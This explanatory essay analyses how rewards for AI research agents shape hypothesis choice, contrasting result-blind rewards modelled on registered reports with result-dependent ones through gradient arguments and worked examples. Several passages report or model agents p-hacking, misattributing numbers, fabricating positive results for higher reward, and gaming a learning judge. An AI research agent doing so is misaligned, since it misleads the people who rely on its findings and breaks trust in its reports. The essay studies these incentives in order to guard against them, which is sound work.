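# Result-blind rewards for research agents and the problem of learning which hypotheses are worth testing

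## Research agents, result-blind rewards and research taste

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with experiments and reports the results. Developers can train it with a reward, a numerical score for each piece of work. A result-dependent reward is higher when the experiment gives a positive, strong or surprising result. A result-blind reward depends only on things other than the result, such as the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the report. Result-blind rewards remove the agent's incentive to invent or exaggerate findings, but they may also leave it with no way to learn which hypotheses are worth testing. The idea comes from human science, where journals have judged some studies without regard to their results since 2013, in a format called registered reports.

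### What a research agent does

Automated research is older than today's AI models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Adam, a robot scientist from 2004–2009 that generated hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments. It worked within a search space that people supplied. Recent systems use large language models, and most work in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory.

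*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. A person names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds up an archive of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for an experiment, then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. Next it writes and runs the code, taking notes after each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to write a paper, section by section. A separate program generates five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. People had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage.

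Research agents differ in how much of the hypothesis selection they do. Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses and leaves the experiments to human laboratories. ScientistTwo, a 2026 system, starts from problems in published papers, along with their datasets and metrics, so people have already made much of the choice of what to test.

### How a reward changes the agent

In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial page, gives the principle behind one common family of methods: make actions that led to a higher total reward more probable, and actions that led to a lower one less probable. For $N$ attempts of $T$ actions each, the course notes in Stanford's *Policy Gradients* write the change to the model as

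$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,R(\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the model's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(\tau_i)$ is the total reward of attempt $i$. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ is the direction to adjust the model to make the action more likely, and the reward scales that adjustment. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, so that actions from attempts that score below the baseline become less likely.

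The same $R$ multiplies every action in the attempt, and the Stanford notes warn that one reward may apply to many unrelated earlier actions. For a research agent, these include choosing the hypothesis, designing the study, analyzing the data and writing the report. Suppose the reward depends on a positive result and the agent got one by dropping inconvenient data. Training then makes the agent more likely to drop such data and to repeat everything else it did in that attempt, because the shared reward does not distinguish a well-chosen hypothesis from a doctored analysis.

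### Positive results, null results and error rates

A positive result supports the hypothesis and a null result does not, but neither is conclusive, because tests make mistakes. In the same way, a metal detector used to find coins on a beach can stay silent over a coin or beep over an empty spot. Statistical power is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, like the share of buried coins that set off the detector. The false positive rate is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, like the share of empty spots that set it off. The prior probability is how likely a hypothesis is to be true before anyone tests it, like the share of spots with a coin under them.

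Dingledine (2018), in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, works an example for a scientist with 1,000 hypotheses, and the numbers carry over to the beach. Take 1,000 spots, 100 of them with a coin, a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector beeps over 80 coins and over 45 of the 900 empty spots, so 80 of its 125 beeps, or 64%, mark a coin. With a weak detector of 30% power, the figure drops to 40%. If the searcher takes the weak detector to a stretch of sand where 40% of the spots hold a coin, it climbs to 80%. In general,

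$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\text{power}\times\text{prior}}{\text{power}\times\text{prior}+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-\text{prior})}$$

In this example, knowing where to search more than makes up for a poor detector. Hypothesis selection therefore affects how much anyone can trust a positive result, even when every report is honest.

Null results also need careful interpretation. If a detector misses 70% of coins, getting no signal is weak evidence that no coin is there. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* makes the same point about small studies that find no effect.

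### Publication bias and p-hacking

Human scientists have long worked under something close to a result-dependent reward because of publication bias, in which a study's outcome influences whether it gets published. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* reports that positive studies were four times more likely than negative ones to be published. Editors and reviewers cause some of this bias, but researchers also withhold their own null results, as Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) note in *Big little lies*.

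Stefan and Schönbrodt define p-hacking as any measure that turns a non-significant p-value into a significant one. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. In their simulations, where no real effect existed, a researcher who measured ten unrelated outcomes and reported whichever one reached significance found an "effect" roughly 40% of the time, compared with a nominal 5%. Researchers can p-hack without intending to deceive anyone, because there is often more than one defensible way to analyse the data.

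*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that when the subjects of an experiment are AI models, trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Much the same is true for a research agent whose experiments are short programs, so it can easily run many and select the results it reports. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. The software around the model can also select results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that the internal reward in two systems favours experiments with strong test results.

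Agents also draw ideas from the published record. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that if that record omits null results, faster research can amplify the omission.

### Registered reports, for people and for agents

A registered report is an article that a journal accepts on its question and design, before the results exist. As *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes, authors first submit a Stage 1 manuscript with their research question, theory, hypotheses, detailed methods and analysis plan, plus any pilot data. Reviewers criticise it and the authors revise it. If the editors are satisfied, they grant in-principle acceptance, which means the journal will publish the finished paper whether or not the data support the hypotheses, provided the authors keep to the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence.

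The authors then usually register the approved plan in a repository, do the study and submit a Stage 2 manuscript with the results added. They may include unplanned analyses, labeled separately. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the data justify the conclusions. They may not reopen the question or the methods, since they now know the results and might object to the design only because they dislike the answer. More than 300 journals offer the format, and null results are far more common in it than in ordinary articles.

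The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page lists the grounds on which a journal may withdraw in-principle acceptance: failed quality assurance, departures from the plan, and problems of clarity or style that the authors cannot fix. Journals also expect checks that should succeed whatever the answer to the research question. One example is a positive control, a condition in which a known effect should appear. If the effect does not appear there, failing to find an effect elsewhere in the study is not evidence that none exists.

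Preregistration on its own is a weaker measure. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, but no journal promises to publish the outcome, so researchers still gain more from a positive result.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that tried the full format on human authors, reviewing experimental protocols before results existed. The format can be adapted fairly directly for a research agent. The agent writes down its hypothesis, the result it expects, the analysis it will run and the outcome that would count against the hypothesis. Software stores this plan before the experiment starts, and a grader, either a person or another AI model, scores it. After the run, the grader scores the report on whether it is complete, matches the plan and the logs, and draws conclusions that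 fit the data. The direction of the result does not affect the score.

The order of these steps matters. Some journals offer a variant, results-blind review, in which the authors already have their results but the reviewers don't see them. Chambers and Tzavella point out that this does nothing to stop authors from p-hacking before they submit. An agent would have the same opportunity if it could secretly run its experiment and register the "prediction" afterwards, so the plan has to be locked by a mechanism that works and that the agent can't tamper with. Such mechanisms are easy to get wrong. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* used custom software to enforce its own preregistration and later found no evidence that the software had ever run.

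Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built a working version of the locked plan for research on simulated four-legged robots. Each experiment has a card on which the agents enter a prediction and state what would falsify it, and nobody can change either once the run begins. The team compared two versions of the system, and each falsified roughly three quarters of its own hypotheses. However, the cards are part of the software around the model, and the team did not use them as a reward to train the model.

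Scoring the report is harder than it may sound, because the grader has to establish which run produced each number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions had passed an integrity check. In a hand-labelled sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A grader that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

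### Research taste and the conflict

A faithful report can still describe a study that was not worth doing. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and they distinguish it from implementation, which is writing code and getting it to run. *IdeaTaste* (2026) counts deciding what to read as part of taste, while *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term "scientific taste" and ties it to the long-term impact of ideas.

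A result-blind reward can teach experimental design, because a grader can tell from the plan whether the experiment would distinguish a true hypothesis from a false one. It can also teach interpretation, because the grader can compare the conclusion with the data. Teaching an agent to choose the question is harder, because a grader who judges a question in advance, as Stage 1 reviewers do, can only forecast whether it is worth testing. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) observes that researchers have to choose a question before they have a reliable short-term objective.

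Rewarding a research agent for its experimental results can teach it something about choosing hypotheses, because the results are the most direct evidence of whether it chose well. But it also gives the agent a reason to misreport, since it gets a higher reward for presenting a null result as positive. A result-blind reward removes that reason but discards the evidence about selection. An agent that tests one hopeless idea after another, with careful plans and accurate reports, receives the same reward as one whose ideas keep turning out to be right.

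A hypothesis can be true without being important, so being right is an imperfect sign that an agent chose well. An agent that tests whether a model makes fewer errors when it has more training data will nearly always get a positive result, and nobody will learn much from it. If another agent tests a data-cleaning step that every laboratory believes in and finds that it makes no difference, that null result could save a great deal of computing. Dingledine describes good science as answering important questions convincingly, a definition that doesn't depend on which way the answer goes. The paper by The AI Scientist that did well at the workshop reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on interesting failures.

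A null result does not automatically earn credit either. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. Some collaborators felt that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work it should measure. A reward for choosing hypotheses well would need to measure importance as well as the outcome, and importance may take years to show. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations as a stand-in for importance.

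## What each kind of reward teaches about choosing hypotheses

### The gradient for the choice of hypothesis

Picking a hypothesis is one of the actions that training makes more or less likely. Write $\pi(h)$ for the probability that the agent picks hypothesis $h$, $R$ for the reward for the whole study and $b$ for the baseline that trainers subtract. The selection gradient is the part of the update that concerns this choice:

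$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(h)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the hypotheses the agent might pick and over everything that happens afterwards, including luck in the experiment. Let $r(h)$ be the average reward for a study of hypothesis $h$. Because $\pi(h)\nabla\log\pi(h)=\nabla\pi(h)$, the selection gradient equals

$$g=\sum_h (r(h)-b)\,\nabla\pi(h)$$

Suppose $r(h)$ is the same number $c$ for every hypothesis. Then $g=(c-b)\,\nabla\sum_h\pi(h)$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. On average, training then doesn't make the agent any more likely to choose good hypotheses over bad ones.

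Individual studies can still earn different rewards. If careful reports earn more than careless ones, the agent will learn to write careful reports. But it will learn to prefer some hypotheses over others only if their average rewards differ.

A nearly flat reward is almost as uninformative as a flat one. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, treat a model's whole output as a single choice and prove that

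$$\|\nabla V\|\le 6L\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward for a prompt, $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible outputs. If the outputs are hypotheses and their rewards barely differ, learning is very slow, even when the agent's choices are far from the best available. In three of seven text-generation datasets, the team found many prompts whose rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them.

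An agent's choice of hypotheses can change even when the selection gradient is zero. The same network chooses hypotheses and writes plans, so training it to write better plans may also shift its choices. Random variation in the reward can shift them too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied the extreme case, in which a coin flip decides the reward. Common training algorithms clip each update, which caps how much one step can change a probability. They showed that clipping combined with random rewards makes a model's outputs less varied, although the clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. An agent with a result-blind reward and an erratic grader could likewise settle on a narrow range of hypotheses without learning anything about them.

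### Why a flat reward favours cheap hypotheses

Experiments differ in cost, and this is often enough to tilt an otherwise flat reward. If $k(h)$ is the computing time that hypothesis $h$ needs and $\lambda$ is the price the trainers put on it, then

$$r(h)=c-\lambda k(h),\qquad g=-\lambda\sum_h k(h)\,\nabla\pi(h)$$

Cost is now the only thing that distinguishes one hypothesis from another, so training pushes the agent towards whatever is cheapest to test.

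The same thing can happen without an explicit penalty. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each study it completes and nothing for a study that crashes. If it completes 90% of its studies of simple ideas and 50% of its studies of ambitious ones, it earns an average of 0.9 per study on simple ideas and 0.5 on ambitious ones. A grader who scores plans may favor simple ideas further, since a rigorous plan is easier to write for an easy question.

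Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, observed this kind of drift. They trained a model to propose ideas for improving the training of language models. Software turned each idea into code and ran it, and the reward was the measured performance, or zero if the run failed. In one of their two tasks, versions of two common tricks made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end of training. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each batch did not clearly improve. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter.

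This reward depended on results, so an ambitious idea that worked could at least earn more than a simple one. If the developers had removed the performance score but still given failed runs zero, the agent would have had even less reason to try anything difficult.

### Three grades of blindness

A reward can depend on the question without depending on the result. This gives three grades of blindness, which differ in what an agent can learn from them about choosing hypotheses.

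A fully blind reward depends on neither the result nor the merit of the question. It can still teach careful design and reporting. Apart from the effects of cost and chance, its gradient with respect to hypothesis choice is zero, so the agent will choose hypotheses about as well as it did before training.

A fixed-judge reward adds a score $J(h)$ from a person or AI model that rates the question before the experiment, much as Stage 1 reviewers do for a registered report. The judge does not change during training. The selection gradient becomes $\mathbb{E}[(J(h)-b)\nabla\log\pi(h)]$, so the agent learns to choose hypotheses the judge prefers. The agent can learn a great deal this way if the judge knows the field, but the judge's errors limit what it learns.

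Those errors can be large. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions from the best of five frontier models explained about half the variation in how 269 untested ideas turned out. It estimated that picking this model's top-ranked idea would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large effects, which is a serious weakness if a few big successes account for most of the value of research. An agent in training also tends to find the ideas that its judge overrates, and a fixed judge keeps overrating them because it receives no results.

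An accurate judge can still be a poor teacher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when scores vary little across the outputs that the model being trained is likely to produce, so a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly than a less accurate one. For example, a judge that scores every proposal between 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10 may rank them perfectly and still teach the agent very little.

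Under an updated-judge reward, the judge scores each question before its result exists, so the agent cannot raise its reward for that study by misreporting. The judge learns from the outcomes of completed studies, so its later scores still give the agent evidence about which hypotheses succeed.

Past outcomes can make a judge better. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict the gains from untested changes to AI systems. They gave it records of past experiments without retraining it. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.628 to 0.729.

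An updated judge still learns little about kinds of hypotheses that nobody has tested, and it has to wait for evidence of importance. Records from one setting can also mislead in another. Wang and colleagues gave the records to a simple statistical method that predicts results from similar past experiments. In one case, it predicted that changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, would improve performance because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used that type of optimizer, and the change made performance worse.

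Misreporting can also increase later rewards. If an agent reports false positives on some topic, the judge learns to rate the topic highly and gives a higher reward for the next study of it. An agent trained over many studies could learn to exploit this, unless the judge learns from independent reruns instead of the agent's own reports.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can test two types of hypothesis. Type A hypotheses are true half the time, and finding a true one is worth 1. Type B hypotheses are true one time in ten, and finding a true one is worth 10. Type A might be small adjustments to a training recipe, and type B new designs for the whole model. The experiments have the same power and false positive rate as the better metal detector in the beach example, 0.8 and 0.05. The rates of positive results are then

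$$P(\text{positive}\mid A)=0.8\times0.5+0.05\times0.5=0.425$$

$$P(\text{positive}\mid B)=0.8\times0.1+0.05\times0.9=0.125$$

We assume for now that only true positives have value. A study of type A yields a true positive 40% of the time, for an average value of 0.4. A study of type B yields one 8% of the time, for an average value of 0.8. The agent should therefore choose type B. The table compares three ways of rewarding it.

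| Payment | Average reward for A, if honest | Average reward for B, if honest | Gain from misreporting a null, A | Gain from misreporting a null, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per completed study | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per positive result | 0.425 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance of the hypothesis per positive result | 0.425 | 1.25 | 1 | 10 |

The flat reward is result-blind and gives the agent no reason to prefer either type. A reward of 1 per positive result teaches it to choose type A, the worse option. Rewarding by importance teaches it to choose type B, the better option, but also rewards fabrication the most, because an agent that reports a null result as positive gains 10 with type B and 1 with type A.

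Suppose a single parameter sets the odds of choosing B, and the agent starts by choosing each type half the time. The selection gradient is then a quarter of the difference in average reward between B and A. The gradient is 0 for the flat reward, about −0.08 for the reward for each positive result, and about +0.21 for the reward based on importance.

The conflict does not depend on the exact rewards. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the rewards for a positive result of each type. An honest agent gets more reward on average from type B only if $0.125\,w_B>0.425\,w_A$, so $w_B$ must be more than 3.4 times $w_A$. Misreporting a null as a positive result gains the agent the same $w$, so the incentive to misreport must also be more than 3.4 times as large for B. When a type of hypothesis rarely succeeds, the agent will only prefer it if the reward for each success is high, and a fabricated success gets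 that same high reward.

The agent also has more opportunities to cheat on type B, because 87.5% of honestly reported studies end in a null result, compared with 57.5% for type A. An agent that reports every null result as positive raises its average reward from 1.25 to 10 on type B, and from 0.425 to 1 on type A.

Rewarding positive results by importance can mislead even an honest agent, because false positives are rewarded as much as true ones. If we add a type C, whose hypotheses are true one time in a thousand and worth 100, about 5% of its studies give a positive result, nearly always a false one. The average reward is about 5.1, four times that of type B, although true positives contribute only 0.08 of that. Training would steer the agent towards grand claims that are almost certainly wrong. Rewarding only results that an independent rerun confirms would reduce both this problem and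 the gain from misreporting.

A fixed judge can favour type B over type A without rewarding any result, so the agent gains nothing by misreporting. Suppose the judge scores each type by multiplying its importance by the estimated chance of a true positive. With accurate estimates, type A scores 0.4 and type B scores 0.8. But if the judge wrongly estimates that only 4% of type B hypotheses are true, type B scores 0.32 and ranks below type A, however many type B experiments succeed.

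Updating the judge could reveal the mistake. It would predict 8 positive results in every 100 type B studies, but 12 or 13 would occur. Chance often moves such a count by about three, so it would take a few hundred type B studies to be reasonably sure of the error. In the meantime, the judge's scores would steer the agent towards type A, so the agent would run few type B studies. The trainers might have to set aside some experiments for hypotheses that the judge rates poorly.

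### What a null result is worth

The example counts a null result as worthless, which is often wrong. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, define the value of an experiment by how much it is likely to change beliefs:

$$\text{value of experiment}=\sum_{y}P(y)\,v(y)$$

Here $y$ is a possible outcome, $P(y)$ its probability and $v(y)$ the value of the shift in beliefs it would cause. One way to measure that value is by how much forecasts improve. Their numerical example uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, which makes a shift in the probability of a hypothesis from $p$ to $q$ worth $(q-p)^2$.

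For type A, a positive result raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.94, and a null lowers it to 0.17. The average value is 0.144, with 42% from null results. For type B, a positive raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.64, but a null lowers it only to 0.02, because most people already expected the hypothesis to be false. The average value is 0.042, with about 12% from null results. A type A study therefore improves forecasts more than three times as much as a type B study. Type B has the higher value only after weighting by importance, at 0.42 against 0.14. Gross and Bergstrom caution that their analysis fits best when the questions are about equally important, since a small shift on an important topic can be worth more than a large one on a topic few people care about.

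They also give a more general definition, based on decisions. Before the experiment, a person with beliefs $P$ takes the action $a^*(P)$ that seems best. Afterwards the person has beliefs $Q$ and may prefer a different action, $a^*(Q)$. If $u(a,x)$ is the payoff from action $a$ when the truth is $x$, the value of the outcome is

$$V(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[u(a^*(Q),x)-u(a^*(P),x)\right]$$

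$V$ is how much better the new action is than the old one, judged by the new beliefs. Its average over the possible outcomes is the value of information. An outcome that leaves the decision unchanged adds nothing to that average.

By this measure, a null result can be the only valuable outcome. In the earlier example of a data-cleaning step that every laboratory uses, suppose the step has a 90% chance of being helpful, and a laboratory gains 1 if it helps and loses 5 in wasted computing if it does not. The expected payoff of using it is $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$, so using it makes sense. Someone then tests the step with the same power and false positive rate as before. A positive result has no value because the laboratories keep using the step, as they would have without the test. After a null result, the chance that the step helps falls to 65%, the expected payoff of using it falls to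 about −1.07, and the laboratories drop it. A null occurs 27.5% of the time, so the value of information is about 0.3, all of it from the null. An agent that earns 1 per positive result would receive 0.725 on average for this study, more than for type A or B, but it would be rewarded only when the result does not change what the laboratories do.

Before an experiment, a judge can estimate the value of information from the prior probability, the power of the test and the stakes. A reward based on that estimate is still result-blind. If developers instead rewarded the value of the actual outcome, the agent could again gain by misreporting, though not always in the usual direction. In the data-cleaning example, it would gain by reporting a positive result as a null.

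A failed experiment can also help the agent make better decisions later. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a result-dependent reward that can credit this. After each decision, the agent's reward is the improvement in its best score so far, $\bar q_t-\bar q_{t-1}$. An experiment that only rules out a dead end receives no reward at that step. However, the total reward from that decision to the end of the project is $\bar q_T-\bar q_{t-1}$, where $T$ is the last step. If training credits each decision with this total, a failed experiment that led to a better one can still receive credit. The intermediate scores are only a proxy for the final evaluation, which the agent cannot see while it works.

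### Learning from outcomes without a reward for them

The gradient argument applies only to what an agent learns from its reward, but a language model can also learn from results by reading them. If reading them is enough to teach it which hypotheses are worth testing, developers could use a fully blind reward and let the agent see how its experiments turned out.

The records that Wang and colleagues supplied improved the model's choices as well as its predictions. When the model had to pick three of sixteen candidate experiments, records from the same setting cut the average shortfall from the best candidate by 58%. Over eight rounds, with 24 experiments in all, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher than without records. In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models ranked the candidates better with records than the strongest did without them. The records also helped far more than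 extra reasoning. The team recommends keeping records of experiments that failed to improve performance. A result-blind reward could help, since it gives the agent no reason to leave failures out of its log.

Si and colleagues found a similar benefit when they put earlier ideas and their results into a model's prompt and asked for new ideas. This search beat generating the same number of ideas and keeping the best one. In one task it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, without changing the model's weights.

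Evidence from biology is more mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested models that choose which genes to study in successive rounds of a gene-editing experiment. Every model did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had been hits, so the models were learning from the results. An earlier study by Gupta and colleagues had found that several such agents were largely insensitive to feedback. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared a model that received repeated feedback with one that made a single recommendation, using 36 assays and a limited number of measurements. It found no detectable advantage from the repeated feedback, though the paper notes that this does not prove the two are equally good.

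Even if an agent's reward does not depend on results, they can still shape its choice of hypotheses through the software around it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that logs every hypothesis with the reason for testing it, the exact change and the result, and reads the log before proposing the next one. The surrounding software keeps a change only if it improves the score and otherwise reverts it. According to the paper, this rule forces the agent to search in small upward steps and affects which hypotheses it proposes.

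The remaining option is ordinary supervised training on the logs, which teaches a model to predict the text of past experiments, including their results. Razin and colleagues point out that the gradient in supervised training need not vanish when the reward is flat. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added logs from research agents to a model's training data. The logs made up 1.6% of the text. The model's score on a test of fixing real software problems rose from 27.67% to 33.33%, and four other coding scores rose by smaller amounts. The team did not test whether the model chose better hypotheses.

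A model trained on research logs may learn to write a plausible log without learning which kinds of hypotheses tend to succeed. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often fail to pick up information that their training task does not require, even if it would be useful later. For example, a model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son" may be unable to answer who X's parent is, though it answers easily when the sentence is in its context. In the paper's experiments, retrieving the relevant past example into the model's context helped with many of these failures, although the retrieval system was idealised and always found the right example. This suggests that developers should keep the logs where the agent can consult them, even after training on them.

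Developers can also make prediction part of the task. Yuan and colleagues had two models forecast each score before seeing it, and the forecasts became more accurate after the first few rounds, although accuracy was not part of the objective. But in four of six comparisons, the best score in the forecasting run was below the average best score in ordinary runs, possibly because forecasting was an extra burden. Developers could reward accurate predictions directly, which would use outcomes without favouring positive ones.

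An agent can therefore learn from results that do not affect its reward. It must also use that knowledge when it chooses a hypothesis, and in these experiments the researchers instructed it to do so. Si and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve on the baseline, and Wang and colleagues asked for predicted gains and used them to select experiments. Under a fully blind reward, an agent that studies its log and chooses well gets no more reward than one that ignores the log, so training does not reinforce the habit of using the log. If the trainers penalize the time or compute spent reading the log, training will tend to weaken that habit. None of these experiments trained an agent on a result-blind reward while giving it a record of its results, so they don't show how long the habit would last.

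## Which studies are chosen when reviewers cannot see the results

A judge that scores hypotheses before an experiment does much the same job as a person who reviews grant proposals or Stage 1 manuscripts, so studies of human reviewers give some idea of which questions such a judge would favour. Gross and Bergstrom argue on theoretical grounds that reviewers who see only a plan steer researchers towards different questions than reviewers who see the results do, even when everyone is competent and honest.

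### Whose beliefs have to change

In one model, an experiment's value is the average shift in beliefs it is expected to cause. People who disagree about a hypothesis expect different outcomes, so the calculation has to specify whose probabilities to use for the outcomes and whose shift in beliefs to count.

Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. They suppose that 70% of researchers are sure there is none and the other 30% are just as sure there is. Researchers who turn out to be wrong value the discovery at 1, while those who turn out to be right value it at 0 because they learn nothing.

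| Who is valuing the experiment | Whose probabilities | Whose beliefs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious researcher | The researcher's | The researcher's | 0 |
| A researcher who wants to publish | The researcher's | The field's | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| Proposal reviewers who consider their own learning | The reviewers' | The reviewers' | 0 |
| Proposal reviewers who consider the field's learning | The reviewers' | The field's | 0.42 |

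Suppose 70% of a field is sure that Mars is lifeless and the other 30% is sure that it has life. A researcher in the first group expects the result of an experiment testing for life to surprise 30% of the field, so they put its publishable value at 0.3. A researcher in the second group puts it at 0.7. Proposal reviewers are split in the same way. If they consider what the field would learn, they value the experiment at $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$ on average. If they consider only what they would learn themselves, they all value it at 0 because they are already sure of the result, and the field stays divided.

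Funders often don't tell reviewers which of these two questions to answer. *Peer review, risky research, and the incentives scientists face* (Gross, 2023) suggests that clearer criteria would help researchers.

Most experiments move beliefs by less than this. To measure smaller shifts, Gross and Bergstrom use a scoring rule, a tool for grading forecasts. A scoring rule $S(P,x)$ gives a penalty to forecast $P$ when the truth turns out to be $x$. It is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty only by stating what they really believe. If an outcome changes someone's beliefs from $P$ to $Q$, its value to that person is

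$$d(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[S(P,x)-S(Q,x)\right]$$

This is how much worse the old forecast scores under the new beliefs. With the Brier score, $S(p,x)=(x-p)^2$, where $x$ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, the formula reduces to the $(q-p)^2$ used earlier. With a logarithmic score, its average over all outcomes is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the experiment, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other.

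### How results reward private knowledge

Gross and Bergstrom then consider a researcher who disagrees with everyone else. Suppose the researcher gives a hypothesis a 90% chance of being true, while the rest of the field gives it 10%, the same chance as type B in the worked example. With the same test as before, a positive result would be worth 0.29 to the field on the Brier measure, and a null result only 0.006.

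A researcher is choosing between two questions. For the first, the researcher puts the chance of a positive result at 72.5% and values the experiment at 0.21. Reviewers of the proposal think a null result is much more likely and value the same experiment at 0.04. For the second question, everyone agrees that the chances are 50%, and the experiment is worth 0.14 to the researcher and the reviewers alike. The researcher should propose the second question if the study needs approval in advance, but pursue the first if reviewers will judge the study on its results.

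Reviewers of a finished study respond to what the experiment found. A researcher with better information can predict that response better than they can, and so benefits from a private belief about the hypothesis. Reviewers of a proposal rely on their own probabilities for the possible results, so the same belief doesn't help unless the researcher can persuade them to share it.

A hypothesis can be too unpopular to be worth testing. If researchers in the field give it a 1% chance, a positive result raises that to only about 14%, because most people will suspect a fluke. The experiment is worth about 0.01 even to a researcher who is certain of success. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this may be why research on a question stops once most people regard it as settled, even if some reasonable doubt remains.

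Lone dissenters are rare, so another simulation models a field with a spread of opinion. Each question divides the field into a majority and a minority camp, with the size and belief of each camp drawn at random. Each of 50 investigators samples 15 questions, holds one camp's belief on each, and pursues the most promising question.

Investigators who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which opinion varied and the field somewhat doubted the claim they favoured. Those who needed a grant chose questions on which average opinion was close to evenly split. When reviewers considered what they themselves would learn, the best proposals were on questions that nearly everyone found uncertain. When they considered what the field would learn, the best proposals would resolve a controversy between two camps, provided neither camp was too set in its views.

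Gross and Bergstrom prove that this difference between the two kinds of proposal review holds generally for experiments that settle a question completely. With the Brier score, the result is simple. Let $\bar p$ be the average belief in the field and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ the variance of beliefs within it. The average value that reviewers give the experiment is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p)\quad\text{for their own learning}$$

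$$\bar p(1-\bar p)+\mathrm{Var}(p)\quad\text{for the field's learning}$$

Disagreement lowers the first value and raises the second by the same amount. In the Mars example both terms are 0.21, so the first value is 0 and the second is 0.42.

On this account, reviewing plans leads even adventurous scientists to submit cautious proposals. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid funding for COVID-19 research. If they had steady funding without constraints, 78% said they would change their research direction a lot, and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research. They found that risky grants were renewed at markedly lower rates than less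 risky ones, and that the penalty was greater in more novel areas.

Gross and Bergstrom expect registered reports to favour cautious experiments for the same reason. They expect the format to change which questions scientists study, but they don't conclude that journals should avoid it, and it may still be better overall. Gross (2024) points out that judging by results also has a drawback, since a risky project that fails can leave a researcher with little to show for the effort.

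### What this means for an agent and its judge

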